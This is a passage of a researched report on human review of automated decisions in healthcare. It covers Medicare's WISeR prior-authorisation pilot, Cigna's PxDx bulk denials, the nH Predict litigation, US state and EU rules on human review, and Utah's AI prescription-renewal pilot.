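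The human check in WISeR does little to catch wrong approvals, a strange choice for a programme whose stated purpose is to stop wasteful care.

Friese told Tahir that 88% of cases in which the clinical data support approval get an "immediate yes". The figure doesn't measure how often the software approves requests that the data don't support, or how often clinicians disagree with it about the requests it doesn't approve.

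Figures from Texas come closer to measuring human review. About 62% of requests there were approved on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Of every 100 requests, about 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those were approved later.

This could mean that physicians corrected the software's mistakes for 22 patients. But the software may have passed those cases on without a recommendation, as it should when a case is unclear, or doctors may have sent in missing records before the physician decided. Readers could tell these explanations apart only if the company published what the software proposed in each case and what information the physician had that the software did not.

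PYMNTS compares the Texas result with Medicare Advantage, where insurers approved more than 92% of requests at least partly. A closer comparison is the prior authorisation that traditional Medicare already required for a few services prone to overuse. Reviewers there denied 22.9% of requests in the 2024 fiscal year, against 16% in Texas. This makes the Texas denial rate look less unusual, but the services differ, so it doesn't show that the Texas reviewers are more lenient or more accurate.

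### Who pays the reviewers

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Before the launch, a Medicare official told KFF Health News that the companies "are prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates" and that several safeguards would remove any incentive to refuse appropriate care.

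Appeals are a weak safeguard if few people file them. In 2022, doctors and suppliers appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare. If they appealed wrong denials at the same rate, a company would keep its payment for about 94 of every 100 wrong denials, even if every appeal succeeded. The actual number should be lower, because doctors can also resubmit a refused request, and the companies' pay depends on the result after resubmission.

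Medicare pays companies less if they have poor quality scores, which reflect the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The digital-rights group EFF, which obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing the government, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

The person who is supposed to catch wrong denials works in a process that makes more money when those denials stand, though this doesn't prove that a clinician has refused a request for financial reasons. A hospital's approver usually has the opposite incentive, since the hospital gets paid if the request succeeds.

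Time is probably not the main obstacle to careful review. Two of the companies issued more than 20,000 denials in the first three months, according to EFF. In the worked example, a careful check takes 11.5 minutes. At that rate, reading all the denials would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly eight clinicians working full-time over the three months. The companies would need more clinicians than that, because clinicians also read the requests they approve.

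### Reported errors

Doctors told Tahir about denials that seemed to contradict the patient's file. A doctor in Arizona asked to inject a patient's neck and received a denial that referred to the middle of the back. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer denied the procedure, saying the patient was numb. Another Oklahoma practice said reviewers asked for images it had already sent.

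The doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these facts. Friese said he had not heard of any such cases. Under Medicare's rules, a clinician should have looked at each refusal before it went out, whether or not AI caused the errors. If one did, that clinician either introduced the contradiction or missed it, though the patient's file would have revealed it.

The cases come from people who were unhappy enough to speak to a reporter, so they don't show how common such errors are. The companies haven't provided that information either. Think Global Health asked all six about their decisions for *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, but only Humata replied in any depth, and it referred questions about denial rates to Medicare. The released records include a guide to audits and quality measures for the companies, but the guide explains how to measure accuracy and doesn't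 report any results.

Washington's contractor, Virtix Health, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. In March, Medicare told the company that some of its decision letters were blank or incomplete and that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Medicare noticed these problems from complaints and totals, which a reviewer looking at one file does not see.

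In Ohio, by contrast, the contractor, Innovaccer, told Medicare about a month before the launch that its software was not fully working or tested, and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Under that arrangement, a rule requiring clinicians to review denials would not have applied to any request.

### Reported delays

The companies are supposed to answer within three days. In February, Medicare told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. It told the Arizona contractor, Zyter, that it had learned of no decision letters going out. One request in the records EFF obtained went unanswered for 83 days.

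Hospitals in Washington also reported long waits. The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for a reply, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, an April 2026 report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the programme. The report also cites a survey of 16 hospitals, in which procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight weeks.

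One patient in the report, a 78-year-old retired mailman, needed an injection for severe back pain. He got a refusal on 4 March and an approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. His case would count as a success in appeal figures, even though he could not drive or leave the house while he waited.

Much of the delay had little to do with anyone's judgement. Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. In Arizona, some doctors with an authorisation still did not get paid, because Medicare needed a tracking number that arrived days later. Adding clinicians would not have solved that problem, and having them check more carefully would have lengthened the queue.

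### The officials' case for WISeR

Officials argue that some of the 13 services attract fraud or do patients little good. Tahir reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, and that the commission advising Congress on Medicare had flagged one of the spinal procedures as overused. Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare, said the aim was to give patients the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you".

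Abe Sutton, who leads the office running the trial, says it should reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. Sutton has also acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. The harm from false rejections therefore matters, because most of the doctors who have to wait have done nothing wrong. Medicare planned to start exempting doctors in July if it nearly always approves their requests.

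Medicare's prior authorisation programme for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, which began in 2014, is a favourable precedent. KFF reports that it saved about $650 million over four years, and Medicare extended it nationwide after finding that it met the conditions for expansion. However, ambulance trips are easier to judge than spinal injections, and the savings figure covers the whole programme, so it doesn't measure how well individual reviewers decided.

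A programme's early results are also a poor guide to its later performance. The chief medical officer of the Texas contractor expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn which documents to send. Hanson points out that Medicare's warning letters are not proof that patients lost care they needed. WISeR may run until the end of 2031, but some members of Congress want to stop it, and the temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December 2026.

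### The Humana and Ochsner pilot

WISeR automates the payer's side of a request. In December 2026, Humana and Ochsner, the Louisiana health system, announced a pilot that mainly automates the hospital's side. It uses AI in Ochsner's patient records and authorisation process to automate most of the preparation, and Humana is already talking to other interested health systems, according to Pifer Parduhn.

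Because Humana sets the requirements and is taking part in the pilot, the software could find a missing document before the request goes out. Humana's denials might then fall even if its medical judgement stayed the same. Its overturn rate might also fall, since doctors would win fewer appeals by adding paperwork. It would be hard to tell from these two figures whether requests had improved or decisions had become more lenient.

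Humana and Ochsner could avoid this by recording each draft before staff edit it, which would show what staff change. But staff can edit a draft and leave its error in place, as doctors did in the experiment with patient messages, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the requests sent.

### Billing

The inspector general's 2022 report also examined 250 refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers to pay for care that patients had already received. It found that 18% of the claims met Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's own billing rules. Most of these mistaken refusals happened because someone overlooked something while processing the claim by hand or because the insurer's software had faults.

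Appeals provide even less information about billing than about prior authorisation. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in marketplace plans. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, whereas Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 80% of their contested prior authorisation denials. This difference does not necessarily mean that claims reviewers are more accurate, because by the time a claim is reviewed the patient has usually had the care, and the dispute may concern a form or a code rather than a medical need.

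Insurers cited a lack of medical necessity for only 5% of denials, administrative reasons for 25%, and "other" reasons for 36%. A rule that clinicians must review denials made on medical grounds would therefore cover about one in twenty denials, unless the "other" group includes more of them.

Medicare's own audit is the best public measure of errors in the provider's favour. Each year, reviewers request the medical records behind a random sample of claims in traditional Medicare and check whether the payments followed the rules. For the 2024 fiscal year, they estimated that 7.66% of payments, or about $31.7 billion, were improper. Many of these payments lacked adequate documentation, which is different from fraud or a wrong code.

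The audit does not rely on complaints, because its reviewers also examine claims that nobody questioned. But it does not separate codes that a person chose from codes that software suggested, or claims that a coder confirmed from claims that went straight to the payer. Companies that sell automated coding publish accuracy figures for their products, but these figures usually measure agreement with human coders, who may be wrong or may have started from the software's suggestion.

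A hospital could fill this gap without much difficulty by giving a random sample of its notes to coders who cannot see the software's suggestions, then comparing their codes with those suggestions and with the claims that staff approved. If the approved claims were no closer to the independent coders' answers than the suggestions were, the approval step would be adding little.

### Telephone and online triage

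In a telephone triage trial, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested software that analyzed real calls to Copenhagen's emergency line for signs of cardiac arrest. When the software flagged a possible arrest, the researchers' system randomly assigned the call to either alert the dispatcher or not. Dispatchers could ignore the alerts.

The software flagged 5,242 calls, of which 654 were cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were about seven false alarms for each real arrest, so dispatchers would have been right to override most alerts. A high override rate can therefore occur when staff are careful but the alert is often wrong.

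A second weakness of override rates is that staff make triage errors too. Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to emergency departments in northern California and compared each patient's assigned urgency level with the care they later needed. The level was too high for about 29% of patients and too low for 3.3%. If a nurse changes the level an agent assigned, the change alone doesn't show which of them was wrong.

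The 3.3% is also a useful baseline for judging an agent, because an under-triage rate of 2% can sound dangerous if the existing process's rate is unknown. The comparison has to use similar patients, though. People in an emergency department have already decided to seek urgent care, unlike most people who send a message to their doctor.

Research on sorting referrals mostly compares software's priorities with those that specialists gave to past cases. This shows how often the two agree, but it doesn't show whether a specialist who sees the software's priority first would still notice an urgent case that the software had placed too low.

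Some English general practices let software book patients directly. One of these systems, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, asks patients about their symptoms, decides how soon they need care and offers them a suitable appointment. In a 2024 evaluation at the Groves Medical Centre in south-west London, it allocated 91% of appointments without any action by staff. The wait for a bookable appointment fell from 11 days to 3.

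This shows that a practice can remove the approval step from most bookings and keep running. It is weaker evidence that doing so is safe, because the main results concern access, and waits can get shorter even if some patients end up in the wrong queue. The evaluation also compared one practice with its own past. Patients began using online forms when the practice stopped sorting requests by hand, so either change could have shortened the wait.

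### Scheduling

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the approval step in scheduling. Doing so would require comparing appointments that an agent booked alone with similar ones that staff confirmed first. Evaluations instead report waiting times, missed appointments or the number of calls that staff no longer answer.

Clinics already hold much of the information needed to measure booking mistakes. A wrong booking often leads to a second one, for example when a patient who needed a 40-minute visit gets a 10-minute slot and has to come back. A clinic could let the agent confirm a random half of its simple bookings without staff approval, then compare how many bookings in each half staff later moved because of a mistake. It would also have to ask patients who did not come back, since some may have given up or gone elsewhere.

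### How often designers include an approval step

Outside healthcare, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) counted approval steps in 6,003 public automated workflows for their paper *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*. The workflows came from n8n, a tool that lets people connect AI models to email, databases and other services without much programming.

| What stood between the AI model and an outside action | Share of workflows |
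|---|---|
| Software rules or checks | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 26.52% |
| Human approval | 2.78% |
| No outside action found | 22.71% |
| Could not be traced | 6.20% |

The 2.78% amounts to 167 workflows. Leaving out those with no traceable outside action raises the share only to 3.9%.

These workflows are not from healthcare, and many are examples or tutorials shared for others to adapt. A company that adapts one may add its own approval step. The count also leaves out some human control. One workflow in the study writes email replies and saves them as drafts, so a person still has to press send, even though the workflow contains no formal approval. On the other hand, Tang and colleagues counted a workflow as having human approval if it covered even one route to an outside action, so some of the 167 may act without approval on other routes.

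Two of their examples suggest designs that a hospital could copy. One passes a request to a manager if nobody approves or rejects it in time. This would help a payer with 72 hours to decide an urgent request avoid leaving it forgotten in a queue. The other reads invoices, looks for duplicates, compares the details with existing records and sends only unclear cases to a person. Its checks can catch a repeated invoice, but may accept an amount that the AI misread if nothing in the records contradicts it.

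### What a comparison group would add

Most of these records describe a system that includes human review, without a comparable system that lacks it. Washington's hospitals reported that waits at least doubled under WISeR, but patients there faced a new permission requirement, new software, a new contractor and a rushed launch all at once. Comparing Washington with a neighbouring state could help show the effect of the whole programme, but not the effect of the clinicians' review of denials, because every version of WISeR includes that review.

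A company could measure that contribution without sending out unreviewed denials. It could randomly assign the requests its software recommends refusing either to clinicians who see the recommendation or to clinicians who see only the patient's file. If the first group refused many more requests, the recommendation would be influencing them. Independent doctors could then examine the cases from both groups to find out whether that influence led to more wrong denials or prevented wrong approvals.

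Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial recognised nearly as many cardiac arrests without the alert as with it. This was clear only because the trial had a comparison group of calls in which the alert stayed hidden.

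## Investigations, lawsuits and laws on human review

Figures on denials and appeals do not show what a reviewer did before signing a decision, but journalists and lawyers sometimes find out from internal documents and former staff. The two most revealing cases, both in the US, concern claims that the insurer Cigna refused in bulk and nursing-home stays that UnitedHealth stopped paying for. Neither case involved an AI agent, since Cigna's software matched codes and UnitedHealth's predicted how long patients would need care. But both raise the question of whether a doctor who signs the result of software's work has made the decision, and that question applies equally to agents.

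### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the billing code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure, the software pays the claim. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used the PxDx system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records. A former Cigna doctor said signing off a batch of 50 took about 10 seconds.

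Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes about 100 hours. At 3.5 minutes each, the time for a hurried approval in the worked example, it would take 17,500 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 50 doctors. On Lijo's curve, a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on each case finds 0.4% of errors, which is less than one of the 200 in the example. The curve may not hold for such short times, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to open and read a patient's file.

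One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with bone pain. The test had confirmed that he was deficient. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had cited the records and still decided poorly, so requiring reviewers to open patient files would not have prevented every error.

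Cigna replied in a public statement that the story was "riddled with factual errors". It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. Cigna said its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them, and that the savings go to its clients. Cigna did not say in the statement how long those reviews take.

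If the 94% figure also held during those two months, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims, and software paid the other 4.7 million without a doctor's review.

Bulk denials can still be correct if Cigna's doctors chose the right diagnoses for the list, since the software would then be applying one sound medical decision to many claims. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna gives the share of the 300,000 denials that were wrong, so the reported time per case, though strong evidence about how doctors reviewed the claims, is weak evidence about the error rate.

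### The Cigna lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. They argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, but that software made the decision instead. Cigna answered that its doctors use the software, called PxDx, but deny the claims themselves, and that this met the plans' terms.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that answer in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Drozd wrote that if a plan requires a medical director to decide, it is not enough that the director "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision. He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse care on medical grounds. On the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2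 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage, a judge assumes that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Drozd therefore did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had signed without reviewing.

Drozd did examine evidence on whether PxDx had processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna sends a specific letter with each PxDx denial, and it had no such letters for these three. Drozd found that PxDx had not processed their claims. He dismissed their complaints about its use but allowed them to amend those complaints. The three had believed that an algorithm refused their claims, which shows that patients can tell little from the result about how a claim was reviewed.

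In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides asked the court to set 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other affected patients. The court's schedule put the trial in November 2027. Another proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

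### nH Predict and the forecast of a patient's stay

nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much care a patient will need after a hospital stay by comparing them with similar patients. Members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and families of deceased members sued the company in Minnesota in 2023. According to DLA Piper (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of a physician's decision, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended.

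The complaint also alleges that naviHealth told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who read the whole file and concluded that the patient needed another week would have had no practical way to act on that conclusion. Staff would have had more freedom if the target applied to an average across many patients.

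The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate", according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). The allegation is weak because the complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which is not the error rate for all denials.

UnitedHealth says the allegations are unfounded and that medical directors make the coverage decisions, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In court, the company has called the claim that nH Predict makes these decisions a "faulty premise".

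In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims. Two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court could therefore compare the company's conduct with its promise without applying Medicare's rules. The plaintiffs have since argued that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they were promised (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition*, August 2026). On this theory, members who did not get that review suffered a loss even if UnitedHealth paid all their claims.

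The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that could settle the dispute, including documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how its internal AI board oversaw the tool, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended when care should end. The company can keep the tool's data, rules and source code private. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

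The same order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but a change in policy or in the mix of patients could also have raised the rate. The records on staff targets should be more informative, because they could show whether reviewers were free to disagree with the forecast.

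In September 2026, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Georgetown Law's list of the main filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling on class certification or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

### How a signature can exist without an examination

Reviewers in an approval step need both time to examine a case and the ability to act on what they find. Cigna's doctors reportedly had no time to examine claims, while naviHealth's staff may have had time but allegedly could not act on their findings. A hospital or payer could easily provide only one of the two. For example, a payer might give its physicians 15 minutes per case but rank them by how often they agree with the software.

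A company can have a business reason to keep reviews short. ProPublica found that Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014. Cigna had been paying for the test without looking at any files. It expected that adding the test would let it refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way, through a nurse and then a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars. If so, reviewing each claim that way would have cost more than refusing it saved.

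In both cases, the useful evidence was about the reviewers' working conditions. Cigna's monthly scorecards recorded how many PxDx cases each doctor handled, and one doctor handled 121,000 in two months. A regulator could not have learned this from the signed letters alone, because every letter named a doctor.

### Which decisions the law reserves for people

By May 2026, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Federal agencies and states have instead added to older rules on insurers' decisions.

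According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers may not judge medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. In Medicaid plans run by private insurers, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny care, but the rules do not mention AI.

California's SB 1120, which the governor signed in September 2024, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The ban on delay matters because an insurer could otherwise let software hold up a request indefinitely without formally refusing it.

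Nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that four more had passed new laws or broad restrictions by July. The details for Arizona in the table come from the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). A clinical peer is, broadly, a clinician qualified in the same field as the one who ordered the care.

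| Rule | Who must make or review a medical denial | What the rule requires of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A health professional | It takes account of the patient's circumstances |
| California | A licensed physician or other competent professional | The professional considers the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history |
| Arizona | A healthcare provider | The provider reviews independently and does not rely solely on another source |
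| Illinois | A clinical peer | An automated process is not the only basis |
| Georgia, from January 2027 | A qualified reviewer, with a clinical peer | AI does not override the peer's judgement |

The laws in the table apply to payers and do not require a hospital to have a person approve an agent's authorisation request, appointment booking or triage decision. A hospital may still need such a step for other reasons, such as its duty of care to patients.

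The state laws also leave many denials uncovered. KFF notes that most of these laws concern medical necessity and may not apply when an insurer refuses a claim for an administrative reason, such as an excluded service. An agent could therefore wrongly reject a request over a missing form without a clinician's review, even though the patient would lose the same care as in a denial on medical grounds.

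### Why the rules cover denials and leave approvals to software

Most of the rules restrict only denials. Georgia's law expressly lets insurers automate tasks and use AI in decisions, but requires a person to review the case before a denial. California's wording is less clear. One sentence reserves all decisions on medical necessity for a licensed professional, but the ban on software mentions only denying, delaying and changing care.

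The main reason for the difference is that wrong denials harm patients, while wrong approvals mostly cost the payer, which already has a reason to look for them. Automatic approval also gives patients their answer sooner.

Workload is another reason. At 11.5 minutes each, carefully reviewing Medicare Advantage insurers' 4.1 million denials in 2024 would take about 790,000 hours, compared with about 10 million hours for every request. Most of the extra time would go to requests that patients and doctors want the insurer to approve.

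The argument about harm is weaker where taxpayers or patients share the cost of a wrong approval. The rules protect patients from wrong denials, but they also give an insurer a reason to accept its software's approvals without much checking, since each denial requires a clinician's time. That may be good for most patients, but it can increase the number of wrong approvals.

An insurer could reduce this risk without delaying care by having clinicians check a random sample of automatic approvals afterwards. It could then use the results to change the software's criteria for later patients, even if it was too late to withdraw an approval.

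### Whether any rule defines an adequate review

None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for a review. Some require the reviewer to consider specific evidence, and Arizona requires independent review. But a doctor could read only the software's summary of a patient's history and still sign a statement that they had considered the history. To enforce an evidence requirement, a regulator would have to find out which records the doctor had opened.

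Federal rules for employers' health plans define independence more precisely, but only for appeals. The person who decides an appeal cannot be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the original decision. A similar rule for the original review would require a physician to judge the request without deferring to the software's recommendation. Physicians could follow this rule more easily if they saw the file before the recommendation.

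A minimum review time would be simple to check and would have ruled out the practice that ProPublica described. It would also be easy to evade, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Cases also need different amounts of time. Confirming that a patient is not a member of the plan may take seconds, while reviewing a disputed cancer scan may take half an hour.

Some states regulate the software more closely than the human reviewers. California requires insurers to review this software periodically and revise it for accuracy, and Texas lets its insurance regulator inspect it at any time. KFF's list of the main themes in state laws does not include a requirement to test how many errors the human reviewers catch. An insurer could therefore comply with a rule on human review without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

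### Employer plans and the push to override state laws

State protections do not cover many people with private insurance. In a self-funded plan, an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and often hires an insurer to run the plan. ERISA, a federal law, exempts these plans from most state insurance rules, and KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. Two colleagues in the same city can therefore have different rights to a human review, even if the same insurer handles both of their claims.

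Drozd's ruling in the Cigna case narrows the gap only slightly. Cigna argued that ERISA overrode California's rule on who may deny care. Drozd disagreed because ERISA lets states regulate insurance, and the rule does so by changing what insurers can offer their customers. But ERISA also stops states from treating a self-funded plan as an insurer, so this reasoning doesn't protect people whose employers pay medical bills directly instead of buying insurance.

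Workers in self-funded plans still have a federal right to a "full and fair" review. KFF notes that the Labor Department has not explained what this means when an administrator uses AI. The department brought a case against a large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without judging whether each one was medically necessary. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients. The case may not have involved AI, but it suggests that the government can enforce the existing standard against automated denials if it chooses to.

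The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. Supporters argue that differing state rules make the United States less competitive, and KFF acknowledges that a single standard could be easier for the public to understand. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* counters that an executive order cannot override state law by itself. The administration's proposals would leave some general consumer protections in place, but it is unclear whether these would include rules on insurers' decisions.

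The California rule that Drozd applied specifies who may deny care and does not mention AI. A rule like this might survive if Congress overrode newer state laws that single out AI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to a system's risk. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, classify patient triage software as high-risk and appointment scheduling as minimal-risk, a category with no specific legal requirements.

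The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients. For private health insurance, it covers assessing customers' risk and setting their prices, but does not mention decisions on individual claims. A European insurer's tool for refusing to cover treatment could therefore fall outside that entry, although the Act separately lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

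A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The authority requirement usefully goes beyond the US rules because it addresses the complaint about naviHealth's staff. A triage nurse who could see that the software was wrong but needed a manager's permission to change the urgency level might not have enough authority to meet the standard.

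The Act does not require a person to approve each triage decision, so a hospital could instead have trained staff monitor the system and intervene when necessary. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. European lawmakers could have written a similar rule for emergency triage, but waiting for two confirmations could endanger patients.

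According to Dennstädt and colleagues, the high-risk duties become enforceable in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Many hospitals may welcome a delay, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready.

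### The arguments for and against mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review can argue that it discourages some denials even when it catches no errors, because an insurer has to decide whether each denial is worth the cost of a real examination. By ProPublica's figures, Cigna would have had little reason to refuse claims for the nerve test if each refusal had required such an examination. Drozd made a related point in the California ruling, that requiring licensed reviewers makes insurers likely to pay more claims.

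The requirement also gives patients something to enforce. Both lawsuits have got this far because the insurers promised that doctors or medical staff would make the decisions. Without such a promise or a law, a patient would have to show that the denial itself was wrong, which is harder and would not reveal how the insurer had treated other patients.

Muney argued against manual review of each PxDx denial, telling ProPublica that it would be an "administrative hassle", require many more medical directors and add to the cost of medicine. He believes everyone gains when insurers avoid paying for unneeded care. His argument is reasonable for low-cost tests with clear criteria, provided the criteria are right and patients can easily correct a mistaken code.

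For prior authorisation, a poor review can be worse than none because it delays the patient's answer while correcting few errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong, and each waits two days for a physician's review. If the physicians sign in seconds, practically all 130 errors remain. If they spend 11.5 minutes on each case and catch 66% of the errors, as the nurses who checked medicines alone did, they prevent 86 wrong denials in about 190 hours of work. The law treats these two reviews almost identically.

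Regulators could distinguish between them by testing the reviewers. They could require insurers to plant incorrect denials in the review queue and report how many the physicians reversed. Independent doctors could also read a random sample of signed denials, as the inspector general's reviewers did for Medicare Advantage. If reviewers caught few errors, the insurer would have to give them more time, better evidence or more freedom to disagree, and could not satisfy the rule by adding another signature.

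## Programmes that replaced case-by-case approval with later review

Most laws on human review require a person to act before a denial. Some programmes instead stop requiring approval of each case once a piece of software, a hospital or a doctor has a good enough record, and people check some of the work afterwards. The programmes differ in how much evidence they require before ending case-by-case approval and in what would lead them to reinstate it.

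The newest programme is in Utah, where a company called Doctronic runs an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions for medicines patients already take. Renewals take up a lot of office time, but they are clinical decisions, so a mistake can do more harm than a booking error.

### The three phases of the Utah pilot

A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

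Utah normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set such a rule aside for a limited trial if the agency that enforces it agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Cases covered | What physicians review |
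|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement states that physicians review every phase-two case, but press accounts differ. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026), a Doctronic co-founder said that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and a random 10% after that, which leaves out phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% sample in phase two.

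The number 250 has caused confusion because the rule changed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the Office's approval.

This is an improvement because, under the first rule, the 250 cases could have been mostly blood pressure pills and antidepressants, and approval would then have ended for blood thinners after physicians had seen hardly any. The list of permitted medicines has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole pilot leaves phase one. Blood thinners may need approval for much longer than the other classes because there are only a few of them.

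A physician's name appears on every renewal in all three phases, but from phase two onwards the patient can collect the medicine before that physician has seen the case. In the signed agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline doctors solely for being the named prescriber, although patients can still sue. The name gives the pharmacist someone to call, but like the signatures on Cigna's denials, it does not show that anyone checked the case.

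### What the first results measured

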